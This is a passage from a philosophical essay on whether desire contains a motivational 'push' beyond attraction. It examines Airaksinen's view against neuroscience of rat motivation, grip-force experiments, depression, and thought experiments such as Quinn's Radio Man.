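Kent Berridge's laboratory has studied the overlap between desire and fear much more closely in rats. Researchers inject a tiny amount of a drug called DNQX into the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, on the side of its outer region (the shell) nearest the middle of the brain. DNQX blocks signals carried by glutamate, a chemical messenger that excites neurons. Faure, Richard and Berridge (2010) report in *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens* that as the injection site moves from the front of the shell to the back, the drug's effect changes from intense appetitive behaviour, such as eating, to fearful behaviour.

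The rats show active fear, pushing bedding at supposed threats or trying to escape rather than freezing. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* compares the shell to a keyboard with desire at one end and dread at the other.

The
 effect of an injection at a given site can depend on the surroundings. In a 2008 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Reynolds and Berridge reported giving rats the injections in different environments, including one that resembled the rats' home, which they preferred, and a stressful one with bright light and loud music. In the stressful environment, the zone where injections produced fear spread forward to fill about 90 per cent of the shell. In the homelike one, the zone where they produced eating spread backward to fill about 90 per cent. The same drug at the same site in the middle of the shell could therefore make a rat eat in one environment and act afraid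 in the other.

In an experiment published in 2011, Jocelyn Richard and Berridge then tested the role of dopamine, which acts on neurons through several types of receptor, including D1 and D2. They added a drug that blocked one of these two types to the injection of DNQX. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a review from the same laboratory, reports that blocking D1 receptors prevented the eating, while blocking D2 receptors never reduced it. The fearful behaviour required both types to be active. Sites in the middle whose effect had changed with the surroundings followed the same pattern, needing only D1 when they produced eating and both types when they produced fear.

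These experiments are the best evidence that positive and negative motivation share a mechanism. The same drug in the same place can produce either, and dopamine contributes to both. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that the two are psychologically similar, because incentive salience, which makes a thing attractive, and fearful salience, which makes it threatening, both make it hard to ignore.

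However, it doesn't follow that the desire to eat and the desire to escape share a component. An injection affects many neurons, and neighbouring neurons may have different functions. *Parvalbumin Interneurons Determine Emotional Valence Through Modulating Accumbal Output Pathways* describes a proposal that one population of neurons carrying signals out of the accumbens serves reward and another serves aversion. In another region, the amygdala, Hagihara and Lüthi (2024) found two clusters of cells that inhibit each other and respond differently to good and bad events (*Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters*). The difference in dopamine receptors also suggests that eating and fear use the shared region in different ways.

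Even if the same neurons produced both eating and fear, they might contribute something different to each, just as the same vocal cords can produce a lullaby or a threat. To find a push in both, researchers would have to show in each case that the motivation had grown while the object seemed no better or worse than before.

There is some evidence that the desire to eat contains a push separate from pleasure. Faure and colleagues watched rats' faces for signs of pleasure or disgust at a taste, and found that blocking glutamate signals changed the rats' motivation without making tastes seem more pleasant. The evidence for a separate push is weaker for fear, because fearful salience makes its target look threatening, so a rat that tries to escape may be responding to how bad the target looks. On this evidence, a push is easier to find in the desire to eat than in the desire to escape, which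 is the reverse of the order in which Airaksinen argues.

### Hopeless love without the symmetry

The man who loves Mary has good reasons to give up. If he accepts them and his love remains as urgent as before, something other than those reasons must explain the urgency. Airaksinen says it is a drive. This argument doesn't depend on a symmetry between positive and negative desire, but Airaksinen doesn't make it carefully enough.

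The man may have been considering the wrong reasons. If his friends tell him that Mary will never love him, they give him a reason to stop pursuing her, but no reason to find her less wonderful. Her appeal could still explain why he lies awake. On Sinhababu's theory, too, the news might not cure him. Sinhababu holds that reasoning can change a desire, whether for love or for an ice cream, only if it starts from another desire. If he is right, all desires resist argument in this way, so the resistance doesn't reveal a special drive in the man's desire for Mary.

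A better test would keep Mary's attractions the same. Suppose that ten years later the man still considers her the most charming person he has ever met, and for the same reasons, but he sleeps well and no longer finds excuses to walk down her street. His opinion of her has not changed, so it can't be what made his love so urgent. A defender of the good-based theory could say that Mary used to appear good to him more vividly, but, as with the shock rod, the defender would need some evidence of this besides the urgency itself.

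We also need to know whether the man is moved by love or by loneliness, because on Pallies's account of mixed desires, his urgency may come from an aversion to life without Mary. Imagine that a spirit offers either to make Mary love him or to make him forget her. If he only wanted his misery to end, forgetting her would do just as well. Many hopeless lovers would refuse to forget, which suggests that they still want the person and not simply relief. But a man who would gladly forget her is more like the woman with the toothache, and his urgency would be no evidence of a push in positive desire. Airaksinen's argument therefore depends on whether this love is positive or negative, though he treats the difference as unimportant.

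At most, the argument from urgency supports a push in some positive desires. Airaksinen thinks that every positive desire has some level of urgency, which a push explains, so even a mild desire must contain a mild push. But this assumes that attraction can't make a desire urgent to any degree. In Mary's case, we have a reason to look beyond attraction, because the urgency faded while the attraction stayed the same. But a woman who wants an ice cream may want it exactly as much as it appeals to her, and walk on if the queue is too long. To show that her desire also contains a push, we would need to find another day when the ice cream appealed to her just as much but she didn't want it at all.

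## Finding something desirable without wanting it: what makes a desire actual

Airaksinen reads classic car magazines and finds most of the cars attractive. He can picture himself owning one, yet he doesn't want any of them. He takes such cases to show that finding a thing desirable is necessary for desiring it but not sufficient. On his theory, desire also requires a push.

### Attractive cars and unbought tea

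Airaksinen contrasts desire with belief. Suppose a woman has seen good evidence that her business partner is a crook but refuses to believe it. We can tell her afterwards that she ought to have believed it, but it would be odd to tell a man who admired a car and walked on that he ought to have desired it. A rational person has no choice about what to believe given the evidence, whereas finding something desirable only encourages her to look into it further. Airaksinen uses this contrast against Allan Gibbard, who explains the desirable as what one ought to desire, and Graham Oddie, who holds that anyone who believes a thing to be good desires it. Airaksinen adds that nobody has the mental resources to desire everything they think good.

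The contrast is a little too sharp. If a father feels nothing at the prospect of seeing his children again, we might well say he ought to want to see them. But he could agree and still not want to, so the example supports Airaksinen's main claim.

Airaksinen describes a person with an actual desire as committed to getting the thing. She keeps it in mind, waits for it, hates to miss the chance of it, and will give something up for it, even if she can do nothing to bring it about. In his view, the cars attract him without a push. He also describes the reverse case, in which a man goes to the supermarket for tea and finds far too many kinds. Unable to choose, the man tells himself that he still has some at home and leaves without any. Airaksinen thinks the drive must still be there, since otherwise the man would not need to deceive himself, but no packet attracts him enough to make him want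 it.

This doesn't seem the best description of the shopper. Tea presumably still attracts him, which is why he went to the shop. He has no preference among the packets, perhaps because a dozen of them attract him equally. His excuse shows that he still wants some tea or other, but not that what survives of his desire is a drive.

The car examples don't clearly show that desire needs a push either. Earlier in his book, Airaksinen defines rational desire without mentioning one. On that definition, a person who desires something lays claim to it, finds it attractive and thinks she can get it. She must also prefer it to what she has and to anything else equally within reach, and accept whatever would come with it. Someone who admires an old car and walks on usually fails one of these conditions. For example, he may prefer to spend the money on a holiday, or have nowhere to keep a car. Airaksinen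 says that a world in which he owned such a car is alien to him. These are ordinary reasons for not wanting a car. To find evidence of a push, we need someone who thinks a thing is attractive, attainable and better than the alternatives, but still doesn't want it.

### Two accounts of where the push comes from

Airaksinen says that he desires ice cream both because it tastes good and because everyone around him is eating it. On a cognitive account of the push, seeing the other people might make him believe that ice cream is the thing to have on a day like this, or that he will feel left out without it. On a naturalistic account, seeing them might move him without any such belief, much as going without food makes him hungry.

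We could try to distinguish these explanations by changing what he believes. Suppose he learns that an advertiser has paid everyone on the street to eat ice cream. If his push came from a belief about what people enjoy on a hot day, it should weaken. If the sight of people eating ice cream stirred him directly, he may want some as much as before.

Both accounts allow for a non-cognitive push, but on the cognitive account, the agent's reasoning has much more control over her desires. A friend can change how urgently she wants something by correcting her beliefs, whereas on a naturalistic account the friend may have to change her circumstances instead.

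### Wanting to be a good father

Hunger fits the naturalistic account and the gourmet's desire fits the cognitive one, but Airaksinen doesn't think the cognitive account is sufficient by itself. He considers a man who wants to be a good father. Suppose the man believes that decent people put their children first, and that this belief gives his desire its force.

The man also likes believing this, and would be sorry to stop. Airaksinen infers that the man wants to hold the belief. But then his wish to hold it needs an explanation too, so the belief can't ultimately explain his wanting. Perhaps he holds it because he believes that family is the best thing in life. If he is attached to that belief as well, the same problem returns. Airaksinen thinks that we must eventually reach beliefs that are not desirable in themselves, which he calls "ur-beliefs". Events in the man's life caused them, perhaps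 his own father reading to him every night.

Other people's desires may also be among the causes. The literary theorist René Girard held that people acquire their desires by imitation. Airaksinen does not commit himself to Girard's theory, but he thinks small children must copy many desires automatically. Adults can copy a desire even while they sincerely believe it is crazy. He concludes that a push lies behind every desire, even if the push is deeply hidden.

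The regress is hard to start because Airaksinen moves from the claim that the man finds his belief desirable to the claim that he wants to have it. This doesn't follow if finding something desirable is not enough for desiring it. The man may find his beliefs attractive without wanting them, just as Airaksinen finds cars attractive without wanting them.

Even if the man wants to hold the belief, the belief may still be what moves him. A woman who hopes she has passed an exam finds her name on the list. She now believes what she wanted to believe, and she goes out to celebrate because she believes it.

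Even if a series of beliefs ended in experience, it would not end in something non-cognitive. A man about to cross the road sees a bus and steps back. Seeing it caused him to believe, without reasoning, that a bus was coming, but this belief can still be false. If he realises that he saw only a reflection in a shop window, he will cross. A belief that someone acquired from his father's bedtime stories can also be mistaken, and he may give it up when he learns better.

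Airaksinen's conclusion also requires that these experiences gave the man both a belief and a readiness to act that the belief doesn't explain. He could support this premise by showing that the readiness outlasts the belief. For example, the man might come to think fatherhood overrated but still be unable to bear missing a bedtime. When people copy desires they think are crazy, they may likewise be ready to act without a supporting belief. These copied desires are better evidence for a push than the regress is, though copying may also change how good something seems, as when a toy looks better to a child once another child is playing with it.

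Airaksinen could instead show that someone can have the belief without the readiness. Philosophers have argued much more about such cases, because they seem to refute the view that a desire simply is a belief.

### Desire as a belief about reasons

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, a chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, Alex Gregory defends the view that to want to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. If a woman has lost her scarf and believes that this gives her a reason to buy another, then she wants to buy another. The reason need not be moral, and it need not outweigh her reasons for doing something else.

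T. M. Scanlon also explains desire in terms of reasons. In his *Précis of what we owe to each other* (2003), he argues that desires involve seeing other considerations as reasons for action, and almost never provide such reasons themselves. If Nora wants tea, for example, she may see its warmth as a reason to make some, but her desire is not another reason.

Gregory's main argument, set out in *Are all normative judgements desire-like?*, starts from the Humean claim that only desires can motivate. People sometimes do things because they believe they have a reason to do them, so these beliefs can motivate, and he concludes that they are desires. He compares this to arguing that H2O is water because H2O can quench thirst and only water can. The argument doesn't apply to every belief about what people ought to do. Jane may judge that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present without being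 moved to do anything herself.

The view also explains why evidence can change what people want. When someone offers a woman a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether she wants it, she thinks about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory says she does this because she is forming a belief about her reasons for going. The difference in direction of fit doesn't refute him, because a single state could both represent it as true that she has a reason to go and represent her going as something to bring about. David Lewis argued more formally against identifying desires with beliefs, using a theorem in decision theory.

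Hunger looks like an obvious counterexample, since people get hungry whatever they believe. Gregory replies that "hunger" covers both a feeling in the abdomen and a desire to eat. The feeling is not a belief, but people usually take it to be a reason to eat. Someone on a religious fast may have the feeling without wanting food, because she believes that it gives her no reason to eat. If this is right, food deprivation leads to the desire only through the person's belief that the feeling is a reason to eat. This account is harder to apply to a hungry mouse, and Gregory thinks that many animals have states that merely resemble human desires.

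Gregory can also explain why people fail to pursue what they think they should. He describes Sally, a smoker who knows she has very good reasons to quit but carries on. She would surely say she would prefer to stop if we asked her, so Gregory concludes that she wants to quit but lacks the motivation. He says people have an enormous number of desires but limited motivation. He compares desire to beer: desire can motivate people without always doing so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always.

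On this view, Airaksinen may well want the cars in his magazines a little, without being motivated to get one. So the disagreement is partly about the word "desire". Gregory applies it as soon as a person sees a reason for acting, while Airaksinen applies it only once she is ready to invest something. But Gregory still has to explain what takes a person from the first stage to the second. The explanation may lie outside the desire, just as whether a glass of beer makes someone drunk depends on her weight and what she has eaten. But if something other than a belief determines whether Sally's desire moves her, Gregory has merely placed outside the desire a factor that Airaksinen includes in it.

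A review of Gregory's 2021 book *Desire as Belief* challenges him with two cases in which a person's beliefs and desires seem not to match. In one, Kunal is exhausted and says he doesn't much want to help at a soup kitchen, but he goes because he thinks he has most reason to help. Gregory could compare him to a woman who says she doesn't want to go to the dentist, then phones and says she wants an appointment. When she says she doesn't want to go, she means only that she doesn't want the pain, and Kunal may likewise mean only that he doesn't want the effort.

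The other case is harder for Gregory. A man who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds him of a strawberry smoothie. He feels strongly inclined to drink it, although he knows it would taste awful and is convinced that he has no reason to. If he also believed that he had a reason, he would be extremely inconsistent. The reviewer thinks the man has a real desire, in which drinking the paint appears to him to be supported by reasons although he doesn't believe that it is. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, also prefers to explain desire by a quasi-perceptual appearance of value, and argues that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence.

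Gregory describes a more modest version of his view in *Are all normative judgements desire-like?* that would avoid this problem. On that version, reflective desires are beliefs about reasons, but brute desires, such as appetites, involve no such beliefs and so could still contain a push. Airaksinen would not be satisfied, since he thinks the wish to be a good father needs a push too.

### Whether judgement can move people by itself

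In *Wanting and Willing*, Marcus warns against conflating two questions. The first is whether a single state can be both cognitive and motivating, so that a person in that state takes the world to be a certain way and is also moved to act. The second is whether reason and passion are separate sources of motivation. Marcus has defended a yes to the first question elsewhere, but here he stays neutral on it and argues that the sources are separate.

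Suppose a man orders lamb biryani because he looks forward to enjoying it. It tastes just as he remembered, but he doesn't enjoy it. Marcus thinks the man was wrong about what he wanted. Now suppose he gives fifty thousand dollars to Doctors Without Borders because he judges that their work deserves it. Soon afterwards he sees an alligator leather jacket and wishes he had the money back. His regret doesn't show that he never wanted to donate, because he wanted to donate based on his judgement, regardless of how much pleasure it gave him.

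If Marcus is right, the donor had an actual desire, and invested heavily in it, without a separate drive, because his judgement that he should give the money motivated him. This could be true even if judging and wanting are distinct states, since judging might produce wanting. So Airaksinen can't show that desire contains a push merely by showing that no belief is also a desire.

But Marcus's account also needs something that can fail while the judgement remains. He describes Billy, an eighteen-year-old who wishes for a successful adult life like his mother's. Billy knows what work this requires, but he doesn't feel like doing it and lacks the self-command to do it anyway. Marcus says that failing to act on a judgement of what to do shows weakness of will. Strength of will differs from a drive such as hunger because it helps people carry out whatever they have judged best. But if two students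 can make the same judgement and only one has the strength to act on it, the judgement alone doesn't explain why that student works.

### Depression and listlessness

Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that through tiredness, illness or despair, people can lose the desire to do something good without thinking any less of it. A doctor who has worked in a poor district for years might still believe that the work is worth doing, that she can do it, and that nothing else she could do would be better, yet one morning not care whether she goes in. She meets every condition in Airaksinen's definition except laying claim to what she values, so she is a much better example than the reader of car magazines.

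Gregory would say that the doctor still wants to go to work but isn't motivated. This is plausible if she lies in bed wishing she could get up. It is less plausible if she feels no frustration at staying there, because she then seems to have lost her interest in the work as well as her energy. Gregory could still call her belief a desire, but it would no longer do most of what people expect desires to do.

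Real depression may not fit this description exactly. *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* argues from empirical evidence that any unusual listlessness in depressed people concerns only their own happiness and well-being, and that their moral judgements still move them. If so, depression doesn't show that people can be indifferent to what they judge morally right. But Airaksinen needs only people who judge that something would be good for them and are not moved to pursue it. The finding does suggest that depression is more selective than the loss of a general push would be.

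Listlessness also doesn't show that the missing element is a separate desire. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* rejects that inference because it assumes that a state can't be what normally moves someone if it sometimes leaves them unmoved. That assumption would rule out the doctor's desires as well as her judgements, since she may want to go to work and still stay in bed.

Depression changes how people's bodies feel and what they feel able to do. *Depression and Motivation* proposes that these changes explain the loss of motivation better than a missing belief or desire does. This supports the naturalistic account only in a general way, because the capacity to act is different from a push to act. A woman with a broken leg can't walk to the shops, but she may want to go there as badly as ever.

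### Squeezing for money

Valuing and effort are more clearly separate in people with a condition called auto-activation deficit. It can follow damage to the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that help people start, stop and switch actions. Left alone, patients do very little, but they can act when someone prompts them.

In *Disconnecting force from money*, published in *Brain*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) compared thirteen such patients with thirteen unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, people could win different sums of money, and they won more by squeezing harder. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly, to gauge how strongly participants responded to the money.

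The two groups squeezed equally well on instruction, and their skin responded similarly to the sums on offer. But the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when more money was offered, while the patients with auto-activation deficit did not adjust their grip to the amount.

Airaksinen's theory predicts this pattern if the damage weakened a push and left attraction intact. The pattern is harder to explain if attraction alone determines how much a person will invest, since anyone who found a larger sum more attractive should then have worked harder for it. A defender of that view can fairly object that skin conductance doesn't measure attraction. People also sweat at the sight of a spider, and the sums may have excited the patients without seeming worth having.

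The experiment also suggests that beliefs are not enough to produce a push. If the patients understood that squeezing harder earned more, they had the beliefs that, on a purely cognitive account, should have moved them. Something else must then be working before such beliefs lead to effort, as the naturalistic account implies.

Gregory could say that the patients wanted the money but weren't motivated to earn it. He would then have to explain why they squeezed properly when told to, since an experimenter's instruction also gives a person a reason to squeeze. Perhaps they did so because the instruction settled how hard to squeeze, while the money left them to decide. But we wouldn't expect that to matter just from the idea of a belief about reasons.

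Alternatively, the damage may have made effort seem more burdensome. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* notes that people with Parkinson's disease who can barely move may suddenly run in an emergency. They seem to have the ability to move fast but usually fail to use it. Mazzoni and colleagues proposed that the loss of dopamine changes how effort is weighed against benefit, so that moving fast is less worthwhile. If the same were true of auto-activation deficit, we could explain it by what the patients valued, without a push. But people who find effort more burdensome should squeeze less for every sum while still squeezing harder for a large one than for a small one. The patients squeezed no harder for large sums, so the explanation works only if none of the sums seemed worth any extra effort to them.

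Money can make healthy people exert too much effort. *A Pavlovian account for paradoxical effects of motivation on controlling response vigour* describes a version of the grip task in which people earned more by squeezing closer to a target force, so squeezing too hard lost them money. The researchers had noticed in two earlier experiments that people squeezed harder for larger rewards anyway, and they ran three more studies to replicate the effect. When the target was low, this tendency would make people overshoot it by more as the reward grew.

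This is good evidence for a push. Someone who wants the money and believes that accuracy will earn it has no reason to squeeze harder because there is more to win. The larger reward may well attract her more, but that gives her a reason to be careful. The extra force doesn't come from her reasoning, and it works against her goal.

Threats of loss have a similar effect on effort. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* reports that how hard 29 people squeezed depended on how much money they stood to gain or lose. They squeezed harder for a large gain than to avoid a large loss, but only by about 1.4 per cent of their maximum force. This fits Airaksinen's idea that positive and negative desires share a push, though similar effort could come from two different mechanisms.

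Psychologists, much as Airaksinen does, distinguish a "directing" effect of motivation, which sets the current goal, from an "energizing" effect, which determines how vigorously a person acts. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* reports that activity in one dopamine pathway was linked to how hard people squeezed for a reward but not to how quickly they began. So the energizing effect may itself have more than one source, and a person could lack the push to start something but still have the push to do it vigorously.

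These experiments support a push that affects how much effort people make, but they don't explain why a man wants to be a good father and doesn't want a classic car. Auto-activation deficit is a general loss of initiative. It shows that people need a working connection between valuing and effort to pursue anything, but not that each desire contains its own push. Similarly, running for a bus requires breath, but that doesn't make breath part of the desire to catch it. Airaksinen needs a push that attaches to some attractive things and not to others that are just as attractive.

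## Radio Man: whether a push alone can make sense of an action

Airaksinen's reader of car magazines finds many things attractive, but nothing moves him to get them. In *Putting rationality in its place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines a man in the opposite condition, who goes after things that don't attract him at all. A strange state disposes him to try to turn on any nearby radio that he sees is off, other things being equal. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else, and there is nothing more to the state than this disposition. Commentators call him Radio Man.

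Quinn accepts that the state helps to explain why Radio Man turns on a particular radio. But he can't see how it gives Radio Man any reason to do so, even when the radio is within reach and he has nothing to lose by turning it on. The state "does not make the act sensible". If a desire can make an action sensible, as people usually assume, it must be more than a disposition to act. Quinn thinks the missing element is a belief that acting on the disposition would lead to something good. He is arguing against philosophers who derive people's reasons from their desires.

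### Causing an action and making it reasonable

In the belief-desire model, desire has two roles. Nora's desire for tea, together with her belief about the kettle, causes her to get up. The desire also shows what she saw in getting up, so that her action makes sense from her point of view. Philosophers call this second role *rationalizing* the action.

An action can meet this standard and still be a mistake. *Desire and What It's Rational to Do* (Shaw 2021) uses Bernard Williams's example of someone who sips gasoline because she believes it is beer. Her action is reasonable given her belief. The desire only has to ensure that there is something to be said for the action as she sees it, even if other considerations outweigh the desire.

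Radio Man's state does the first job. Quinn built the causal connection into the case, and the state works together with beliefs as a desire should. If Radio Man realises that a radio is unplugged, he will presumably look for a socket. If pressing a button stopped turning radios on, he would stop pressing it, so he might even pass Heyes and Dickinson's test for belief. His choice of means is reasonable too. If we asked why he was crawling behind the sofa, he could say that the socket was there. The only thing he could not explain is why he wants the radio on.

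Quinn's argument therefore counts against the "hydraulic" view of desire if its defenders also expect desires to rationalize actions. It isn't an objection to using the belief-desire model only to explain what causes behaviour. It also has little force against Airaksinen, who thinks that an actual desire requires an attraction as well as a push, because the attraction could make the action sensible.

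### Denying the desire, or accepting a weak reason

Defenders of a motivational view can deny that Radio Man has an ordinary desire. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, argue that to want something over a period of time is to have a complex set of dispositions. The set must include a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring the thing about, but that disposition alone isn't enough. Radio Man has only this disposition, so philosophers who agree with Döring and Eker could say that he doesn't want the radios on.

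Whether this helps depends on what the other dispositions are. Suppose that Radio Man also saves up for batteries, plans his walks to pass electrical shops, and talks his neighbours into leaving their radios on. He now behaves much more like someone who wants radios to be on, but his behaviour makes no more sense than before. If we add instead that he is disappointed by a broken radio and delighted when an old one starts working, we begin to understand him. But then his feelings make sense of his action, so the theory is no longer purely motivational. Some philosophers do add feelings to their account. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, notes that Michael Smith, a prominent defender of a motivational theory, takes Radio Man to lack a disposition to feel pleasure when his desire is satisfied.

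Another defence is that Radio Man does have a reason, but a very weak one. Mark Schroeder, who defends a desire-based theory of reasons, has argued that when we say someone has "no reason" to do something, we may be conveying only that she has no reason strong enough to act on. Suppose a woman who likes gin learns that the gin at the bar contains gasoline. We would naturally say she has no reason to drink it. Strictly, her liking for gin is still a reason, but the gasoline far outweighs it.

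In Radio Man's case, however, nothing outweighs the supposed reason, because in Quinn's example turning on the radio has no drawbacks. When nothing counts against an action, a slight reason is usually enough. For example, a slight liking for mints makes it sensible to take one from the bowl on a restaurant counter. If Radio Man had even that much reason, turning on the radio beside him should seem just as sensible, but it doesn't. A defender might answer that we judge tiny reasons badly. Perhaps we do, but she would still have to explain why a mere disposition supplies any reason at all.

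She could instead give up the assumption that desires supply reasons. Smithies argues that a person has some reason to pursue whatever she wants for its own sake. Since Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios, it follows that he doesn't want to. But philosophers such as Scanlon reject the first premise, so they can say that Radio Man has a desire that gives him no reason. This is consistent, but something else, such as the warmth of Nora's tea, must then do the second job, and Radio Man sees nothing of the kind in a radio.

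### A need that the agent feels

Friedrich (2017), in *Desire, mental force and desirous experience*, agrees with Quinn that a disposition to move in some direction isn't an evaluation. He looks for the missing element in how people experience what they want. If I state that Sam smokes habitually, and then order Sam to smoke habitually, my two sentences have the same *content*, Sam's habitual smoking, but I put it forward with different *force*. Friedrich thinks thoughts can differ in force too. One person may believe that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* while another merely entertains the idea. Both thoughts have the same content, but only the first person takes it as a fact.

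Friedrich holds that desire has a mental force of its own. A person who wants something experiences it as having to become real, which Friedrich calls a *felt need*. This isn't a biological need, since the person may come to no harm without the thing. It can be as strong as in Rachel's cry in the Bible, "Give me children, or else I die", or as mild as in "if only". A person can act on the desire without feeling this need, provided that the desire could in principle be felt in this way.

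Suppose that whenever Radio Man sees a silent radio, he feels that it must be on. He now resembles a guest who notices a crooked picture and can't leave it alone. We understand the guest better than we understood the original Radio Man. But this may be because most people prefer pictures straight, or because getting rid of such a feeling is a relief. If Radio Man turns on the radio for relief, turning it on is only a means, and a pill that removed the feeling would serve him just as well.

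Friedrich's view requires the felt need to make sense of the action even for a man who would refuse the pill and insist that the radio had to be on. One could object that this man merely feels the push that the original Radio Man did not feel, and that feeling a push isn't a reason to go along with it. Friedrich can reply that feeling that something must be so is more than feeling a tug in the arm, because it already favours one outcome. This reply is fair and perhaps enough for the very low standard he sets, but the man still can't tell anyone else what is so good about the radio.

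### Pleasure in the thought of it

Smithies thinks Radio Man lacks pleasure. On his hedonic theory, to want something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when one imagines it or displeasure when one imagines its absence. The pleasure must be in the thing imagined. If a quirk of the brain gave a woman a pleasant tingle in her toes whenever she thought of rain, it wouldn't follow that she wanted rain.

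The theory concerns imagining an outcome rather than getting it, because some desires disappear once their fulfilment is certain. Smithies describes Charlotte, who wants to watch a sport called bossaball again but would lose interest if she learned that she was going to see it, or that she never would. She has no tendency to be pleased on learning that she will watch it, but she enjoys the thought of watching it while she doesn't know whether she will.

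It seems right that Radio Man would have some reason to turn on a radio if he enjoyed the thought of one coming on. His lack of such enjoyment also explains why he can't learn what he is disposed to do in the usual way. A woman can usually find out whether she wants another glass of wine by imagining one and noticing how she feels. Radio Man can't do this, so he would have to infer his disposition from his behaviour, perhaps by noticing how often he turns on radios.

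Smithies concludes that a push is neither sufficient nor necessary for desire. For motivation without desire, he adapts an example from David Lewis, in which a madman holds his hand over a flame. The pain hurts him as it would anyone else, and intuitively he wants it to stop, but it motivates him to keep his hand there. For desire without motivation, Smithies turns to Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and unable to act but care a great deal whether the sun shines. Döring and Eker deny that the Weather Watchers, as Strawson describes them, have such desires.

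Friedrich objects that enjoying a thought isn't the same as wanting it to come true. In an example he takes from the philosopher Mark Johnston, a man loves to imagine himself working in a soup kitchen, but the actual work doesn't appeal to him. He enjoys seeing himself in a good moral light without having to do the work. Smithies discusses a similar case, in which someone enjoys fantasizing about leaving his family and job to live alone in the woods. He suggests that this person does want to go, though much less than he wants to stay. That is plausible for the woods but less so for the soup kitchen. Smithies could say, as he does about people who enjoy horror films, that the dreamer enjoys the act of imagining but takes no pleasure in what he imagines.

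The dispute doesn't affect the verdict on Radio Man, because he has no pleasant thoughts of either kind. If the rats that returned to the electrified rod felt no pleasure at the prospect, they were in much the same position.

### The appearance of something good

Quinn's proposal implies that Radio Man would need to think that turning on radios leads to something good for his action to make sense. Smithies and Shaw find this too demanding. Shaw describes a small child, Uma, who wants the ice cream at a restaurant. It makes sense for her to choose it, although she has no idea what a reason is. If an adult's desire for ice cream makes the same choice sensible, it would be strange for Uma's choice to have a completely different explanation.

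Quinn's proposal is a good-based theory of desire, traditionally called a *guise of the good* theory. Shaw argues that existing versions fail for desires that simply come over people, such as a sudden wish for something sweet. Gregory's view, that desires are beliefs about reasons, has the same difficulty with Uma as Quinn's. It also has trouble with Tom, who loves chocolate and sees a dry-looking cake with a lavish chocolate coating. A scientist then alters Tom so that chocolate will cause him pain and give him no pleasure, and she tells him this. Tom believes her, so the only thing that had seemed good about the cake now counts against eating it, but he still feels inclined to eat it. Gregory has said that a heroin addict in a similar case has a primitive drive, not a desire. Shaw replies that we shouldn't refuse to call Tom's inclination a desire merely because it persists against his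 judgement.

Some philosophers say instead that the cake still *appears* to Tom to give him a reason, as a straight stick in water still appears bent. But for something to appear to her to be a reason, Uma again needs the concept of a reason. Others, including Karl Schafer and Sergio Tenenbaum, avoid this by making goodness part of the attitude. On their view, Uma thinks of eating ice cream in a favourable way without thinking that it is good. Shaw complains that they never explain the difference. Friedrich explains it by identifying the favourable way of thinking with a particular experience.

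Shaw's explanation appeals to biological function. When a shopper sees a punnet of strawberries and wants some, their plump red flesh keeps drawing her attention, and she feels an impulse to treat it as a point in favour of eating them. The mechanisms that produce such desires exist because they led our ancestors to eat, drink and flee when necessary. Shaw therefore regards the desires as exercises of a skill at responding to reasons, just as a shot is an exercise of an archer's skill. The shopper acts on the strawberries' redness and plumpness without having to think that these are reasons.

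Shaw doesn't discuss Radio Man, but the account fits the case well. Radio Man's state motivates him as an ordinary desire would, but it lacks the other half of desire, because nothing about a silent radio strikes him as a point in favour of turning it on. The account fits less well with a slightly different case, in which two men both find that a radio's silence grabs their attention and seems to call for action. One acquired this tendency through the normal workings of the brain's learning system, and the other from a blow to the head. On this account, only the first man's action should be reasonable, because only he is exercising a skill that the learning system exists to provide. But everything seems the same to both men, and whether an action makes sense from someone's point of view shouldn't depend on a history he may know nothing about.

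### Two senses of wanting

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that "want" has two senses, and that Radio Man wants to turn on radios only in the behavioural sense. In that sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so they want to do everything they do voluntarily. In the other sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them. Heathwood takes an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a country walk after a morning at his desk. A note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on Gosling's company, and Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. Gosling can truthfully say that he didn't want to go at all, but because he chose to go, he wanted to do so more than he wanted to walk, in the behavioural sense.

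Heathwood asks which desires make a person's life go better when they are fulfilled. He answers that only genuine attractions do, so Radio Man gains nothing from a house full of playing radios. Heathwood compares Radio Man to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which won games without any enthusiasm for winning.

This seems right about well-being, but it doesn't explain why Radio Man's behaviour makes no sense. Gosling isn't attracted to his visit either, but it makes sense because he knows that his company will help. Radio Man has neither an attraction to what he does nor any consideration in favour of it. A theory that allowed only pleasure to make actions reasonable would wrongly count Gosling's visit as unreasonable. Smithies avoids this mistake by allowing that moral considerations may also provide reasons, whatever a person wants.

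Heathwood adds that we could treat wanting as a single state with two magnitudes: how much it influences what a person does, and how strongly its object attracts her. Either could be zero. Gosling is strongly attracted to the idea of a walk but spends his afternoon on something else. Radio Man's state has a strong influence on what he does, though its object doesn't attract him at all.

### Before the decision

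Tamar Schapiro's *Feeling Like It* (2021) examines the push at the moment when someone feels like doing something but hasn't yet decided whether to do it. A man who has resolved to go to bed early feels like watching another episode. He didn't choose to feel this way, and he hasn't yet done anything he would have to justify. Schapiro describes his inclination as the activity of an "inner animal", a part of him that responds by instinct to what is in front of him without asking whether there is any reason to. She denies that it is just a force acting on him or a judgement he has reached. If he stays up, he does so because he decided to go along with the inclination.

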